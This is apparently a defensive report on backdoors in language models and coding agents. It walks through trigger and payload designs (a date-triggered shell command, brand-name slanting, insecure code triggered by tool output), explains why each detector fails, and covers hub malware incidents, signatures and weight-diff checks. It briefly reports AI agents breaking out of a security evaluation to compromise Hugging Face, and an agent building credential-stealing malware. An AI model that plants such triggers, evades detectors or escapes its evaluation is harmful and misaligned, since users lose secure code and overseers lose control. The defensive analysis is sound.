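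Most published detection rates come from tests against attackers who did nothing to prepare for the defence. An attacker who controls training can run any public defence before releasing a model and keep the version that passes. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for detection methods, includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some of the methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

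### A date and a shell command

A coding agent could start adding an attacker's command to its work once the year in its prompt is 2027. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to outcomes like this, where an attacker's code runs on the victim's computer.

ONION can't detect the trigger, because a date is normal in a system prompt. STRIP could work if the defender changes the request but not the date, and if the agent then issues the same command every time. ConfGuard has its best chance here, because a command that downloads and runs a program was the main payload in its tests. But the command has to be fixed and long enough, and ordinary code will cause false alarms.

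A guardrail might detect a command that runs a program from an unknown address. The agents trained by Pallakonda and colleagues only sent data somewhere, and the results of Boisvert and colleagues are a reason not to rely on a guardrail to detect that. A fixed rule about which addresses an agent may contact would be more dependable than judging each command.

Because the trigger is in the date, every request from 1 January onwards contains it, and the number of alarms should jump overnight. An operator who plots alarms by day would notice the jump even if the defence had a high false alarm rate, and could confirm the cause by running the same tasks with last year's date.

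Recovering a trigger from its payload is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", knowing only the payload. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A common word and slanted answers

Suppose a chatbot praises one company's products whenever a user mentions the company. The trigger is a name that many users type, and the payload is a slightly too favourable answer that differs each time.

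ONION might delete an unfamiliar company name, but it would do the same to every other unfamiliar name, leaving the chatbot unable to answer the question. STRIP and ConfGuard would have no fixed output to detect. Wang and colleagues give a politician's name as an example of a trigger that users type unknowingly, but they did not test slanted answers. A guardrail would be checking a polite, helpful reply. A probe would depend on whether the model treats a biased recommendation as misbehaviour, which nothing in its training requires. CleanGen might detect that a second model answers differently, but two models without backdoors can also disagree about which phone is best.

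No single answer contains much evidence of this backdoor, so the operator needs to compare many answers rather than check them one by one. If the chatbot recommends the company's product in 60% of suitable conversations and a comparable rival's in 50%, just under 400 answers about each would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Repeating the same requests with the names swapped would make the comparison fairer. Because the trigger is so common, a tester could also run this comparison before deployment.

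It is hard to know which name to examine. Logs of thousands of companies would show some gaps by chance, and others because one product is better.

### Text from a tool and subtly insecure code

In the third case, a coding agent reads a certain string in a file or an error message and then writes code with a small security hole. The code does what the user asked.

ONION should be able to find the trigger string in a film review if the string is odd. Tool output, however, is full of file paths, version numbers and random identifiers, all of which have high perplexity. ONION would remove many of them, and the agent needs them. STRIP would also damage the task, because it would mix the agent's files with others. It would have no fixed answer to look for either, because the insecure code depends on what the user asks for.

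ConfGuard raises an alarm when a model produces a long run of output with high certainty. The flawed lines vary from program to program, so they may not produce such a run, while harmless boilerplate does. CounterSteer acts on tool output, but it may not work here because its direction represents following an instruction, and the trigger need not tell the agent to do anything.

*Watch the Weights* could in principle detect this backdoor if it came from fine-tuning and the defender had the base model and typical recordings of the agent's work. A probe might also detect it if the model represents the flaw as deliberate. Neither has been shown to do this with a tolerable false alarm rate in a working coding agent.

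A guardrail that screens for harmful text will probably pass code in which a backdoored agent has planted a vulnerability. An ordinary security checker may find the vulnerability if it is of a known type, but that is only weak evidence of a backdoor, since models also write insecure code by accident. The user has to fix the code either way, so the most useful check here is a security review of everything the agent writes, whether or not anyone suspects a trigger.

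## Knowing where a model came from and limiting what it can do

A good result on clean data barely changes the chance that a model has a backdoor, so a user's confidence rests mostly on the chance they started with. That starting figure depends on who made the file and who has handled it since. If $p_i$ is the chance that the $i$th of $k$ handlers introduced a backdoor, knowingly or not, and these chances are independent and small, then

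$$P(\text{backdoor})=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)\approx p_1+p_2+\dots+p_k$$

Suppose a model has passed through its developer, someone who fine-tuned it, someone who quantised it and the hub that stores it, and each had a 0.1% chance of adding a backdoor. The chance that the model has a backdoor from at least one of them is about 0.4%. A user who downloads the developer's own release from the same hub avoids the risk from fine-tuning and quantisation by others, which halves the chance to about 0.2%.

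Some of the people who could alter a model are easy to overlook. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists insiders, people with a stolen account and intruders in a build pipeline among those who could plant an edit like Lazarus. Attackers can also break into the hub's own servers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in the year. According to Zeng and colleagues, these were OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a security evaluation and compromised part of the hub's production systems in July.

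### Attacks on people who download models

Nobody has good figures for the $p_i$, but one scan gives some evidence about attacks in general. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total.

One attacker used a chat template with a trigger, much like the one Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other attacker hid a remote-control program at the end of two model files. Days later, the attacker rewrote the templates so that the models prompted users to run a command that unpacked the program. Hugging Face had blocked all five models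 by 29 November, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*.

Five models in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden bytes and would have missed a backdoor in the weights, so this rate is not an estimate of how common backdoored weights are.

Counting repositories is also the wrong way to measure a user's risk, because downloads are so uneven. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one repository that posed as an OpenAI release and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May. Its loading script installed password-stealing software. It was also on Hugging Face's trending list, so a user who took popularity as a sign of safety would have been more likely to choose it.

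These attackers used scripts, templates and hidden programs. No public report seems to describe a comparable attack through a language model's trained weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus, and the TrojAI programme found no coordinated attack, but both could report only what they could detect. Security companies know how to recognise a password stealer, but a victim whose agent leaked a key might never connect the leak with six edited neurons. The lack of reports is therefore much weaker evidence that attacks through weights are rare than it would be for ordinary malware. A better reason to think they are rare is that simpler methods still work well for attackers.

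PoisonGPT was a demonstration of the risk from tampered models, though people sometimes cite it as a real attack. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to state one chosen falsehood. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model hub, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, mentions PoisonGPT as evidence that conditional behaviour of this kind has already appeared "in the wild". However, the falsehood was a wrong answer to a particular question rather than a response to a secret trigger.

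### The falling cost of tampering

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Three of the models decide whether an image is safe to publish, and two read text in documents. The agents, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, read the models' weights and edited them directly, without any training. They also designed the trigger, a change to the picture too faint for a person to see.

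When the trigger was present, the moderation models rated 93% to 100% of harmful images as safe, and the document readers gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by at most about two percentage points. Each completed run cost between $10 and $30 in model fees and changed less than 0.03% of the weights. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

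The price is very low, though it excludes the rented processor and the researchers' work in setting up the experiment. The backdoors in the Jane Street contest apparently took 20,000 GPU hours, although in much larger models. If an agent can do the work in an afternoon, a handler no longer needs much money or expertise to tamper with a model. That raises the $p_i$ of anyone who had a motive but lacked the skill.

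Edits that take little effort to make may also be easier to find. Dabholkar and colleagues gave another agent read-only access to the weights, with no clean copy to compare them with, and it flagged all seven backdoored models and no clean ones. With so few backdoored models, the true detection rate could be as low as about 65%.

Some of the edits also failed under compression. When the researchers quantised the two backdoored versions of one moderation model to 8 bits per weight, both gave malformed answers to nearly every clean input, so anyone who did the same would have noticed a problem. The unedited model still worked at 8 bits. However, a backdoored version of another moderation model kept its normal behaviour and its backdoor at both 8 and 4 bits.

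### What a signature proves

A digital signature can reduce the number of handlers the recipient has to trust. The developer runs each file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

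If the signature and fingerprints match, someone with the developer's key signed the list of fingerprints, and the files have not changed since. The recipient then doesn't need to trust anyone who only stored or forwarded the files, including the hub. A fingerprint posted beside the download link offers much less protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the fingerprint too.

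Zeng and colleagues suggest that a manifest also record a model's history, including its origins, its relation to earlier versions and each fine-tuning step. They point to two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. AIBOM is an AI version of the bill of materials that software companies use to list a program's components. C2PA is a standard for authenticating photographs and other media that now also covers models, training datasets and software.

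A signature on such a record proves who made the statements in it, but not that they are true. If a manifest names a public dataset, the recipient can check that their copy has the right fingerprint. To confirm that the supplier trained on that dataset and nothing else, they would have to repeat the training. Few could afford that, and the resulting weights would rarely match the supplier's exactly. Even an honest and complete record may list a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents, in which case the developer would in good faith put a valid signature on a backdoored model.

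Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the file, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the change has to sign the new version, and the recipient has to decide whether to trust that person. A recipient who has the signed original can often avoid relying on someone else's quantised version by quantising the model themselves.

Checking the signature only at download leaves users exposed to later changes. The attacker who rewrote the chat templates did so after publishing the models, and anyone who fetched the latest version automatically would have received the change. A user can prevent this by pinning the exact version and checking its fingerprint each time the model loads. The manifest also has to cover the template, which some formats store in a separate file from the weights.

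### Comparison with the declared base

When a supplier has changed a model on purpose, a signature can't show whether the changes are harmless. But a recipient who has the base model can see what they were. For each neuron $n$, let $w_n$ be its weights in the base and $w'_n$ its weights in the new version. The relative change is

$$r_n=\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Microsoft recommends this kind of comparison before deployment and after every update, as Pogorelec reports, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons show large changes in a few places.

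Suppose legitimate fine-tuning changed each of 12,000 neurons in a layer by about 1%, and an attacker then completely rewrote seven of them, so that $r_n$ is about 100% for those seven. The average change rises only from 1% to 1.06%, which is too small a rise to notice. But if the recipient sorts the neurons by $r_n$, those seven are at the top, with changes about a hundred times larger than the rest. The recipient therefore has to check the largest changes, not the average. Quantisation adds a small rounding error to every weight, but changes this large should still stand out.

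A few large changes don't prove sabotage. Dabholkar and colleagues cite several studies that used direct weight edits for harmless purposes, such as improving a model's mathematics. If honest developers adopt this method, localised changes will become a weaker sign of tampering, and suppliers will need to say which edits they made and why.

The comparison also fails for some backdoors. If the base model was already poisoned, both files contain the same backdoor, so it doesn't appear in the difference between them. If a supplier fine-tuned on poisoned data, the backdoor's changes are mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, and the comparison doesn't always reveal them, though it helped with one of the Jane Street models. Sometimes there is no base to compare with, because the developer trained the model from scratch or never released the earlier version.

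| How the backdoor got in | What a signature check shows | What comparison with the base shows |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the file on the hub after signing | That the file changed | Where it changed |
| An impostor published an edited copy under a similar name | That the signer is a stranger, if the user knows the real developer's key | The edit, if the user finds the real model |
| An insider edited the weights before signing | Nothing | The edit, if an untouched earlier version survives |
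| A supplier fine-tuned on poisoned data | Nothing | Broad changes that look like ordinary fine-tuning |
| The developer pretrained on poisoned web pages | Nothing | Nothing, because the base has the backdoor too |

Two of these routes, both through training data, leave little or nothing for either check to find. For those, the recipient has to rely on the supplier's care in choosing data or on methods that look for the backdoor itself.

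### Limits on what an agent can do

Restrictions on an agent work whether or not its operator knows that the model has a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues point out that a payload of a few tokens can download a script of any length, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions, not the payload's length. To steal a password this way, the agent needs a command line, a network connection and access to the password, so an operator can prevent the theft by removing any one of them.

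According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which a model with ten edited neurons worked normally on a web server for three turns, then ran the attacker's script when the trigger appeared in an error message. The script had full administrator rights, but only inside a test container.

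How well network limits work depends on which addresses the operator allows. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent published fake models that stole credentials and sent them to Hugging Face itself. The security company JFrog, which discovered the models, found no real victims. But a firm that allowed connections only to Hugging Face, so that its staff could download models, might still have let the stolen data out unless it also blocked uploads.

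These limits can also produce evidence of a backdoor if it activates without its trigger. In one set-up where Zeng and colleagues let their edited Nemotron model generate text freely, the command appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. A sandbox could block and record each of these commands.

These measures do little against payloads that are words. The backdoored moderation models needed no permissions to do harm, because their payload was the verdict "safe". A chatbot that recommends one company's products too warmly needs none either. Words can also get around a sandbox. The malicious templates that Düzgün found made models produce messages asking the user to run a command, and a user who obeyed would have run it on their own computer with their own permissions.

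### Official tests and guidance

CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, has assessed some of the open models that firms might deploy, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. These findings are useful to a buyer but provide little evidence about backdoors, because hijacking tests use hostile instructions, not secret triggers.

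A commentary at Just Security proposes that the government and American developers write testing standards that any trustworthy model would have to meet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, could issue them as guidelines but could not make them binding. The commentary lists the presence of backdoors among the properties these standards could measure, which is too optimistic. A laboratory can measure how well a known trigger works, or how often a scanner finds known kinds of backdoor, but no test can certify that an ordinary language model has no backdoors.

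A standard could more easily require things a buyer can check, such as a valid signature, a named base model and audit results. Zeng and colleagues similarly advise firms to ask vendors to disclose the base model, the modifications made to it and any audit results. They also want hubs to show a model's provenance and audit status before anyone downloads it, with a warning that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.
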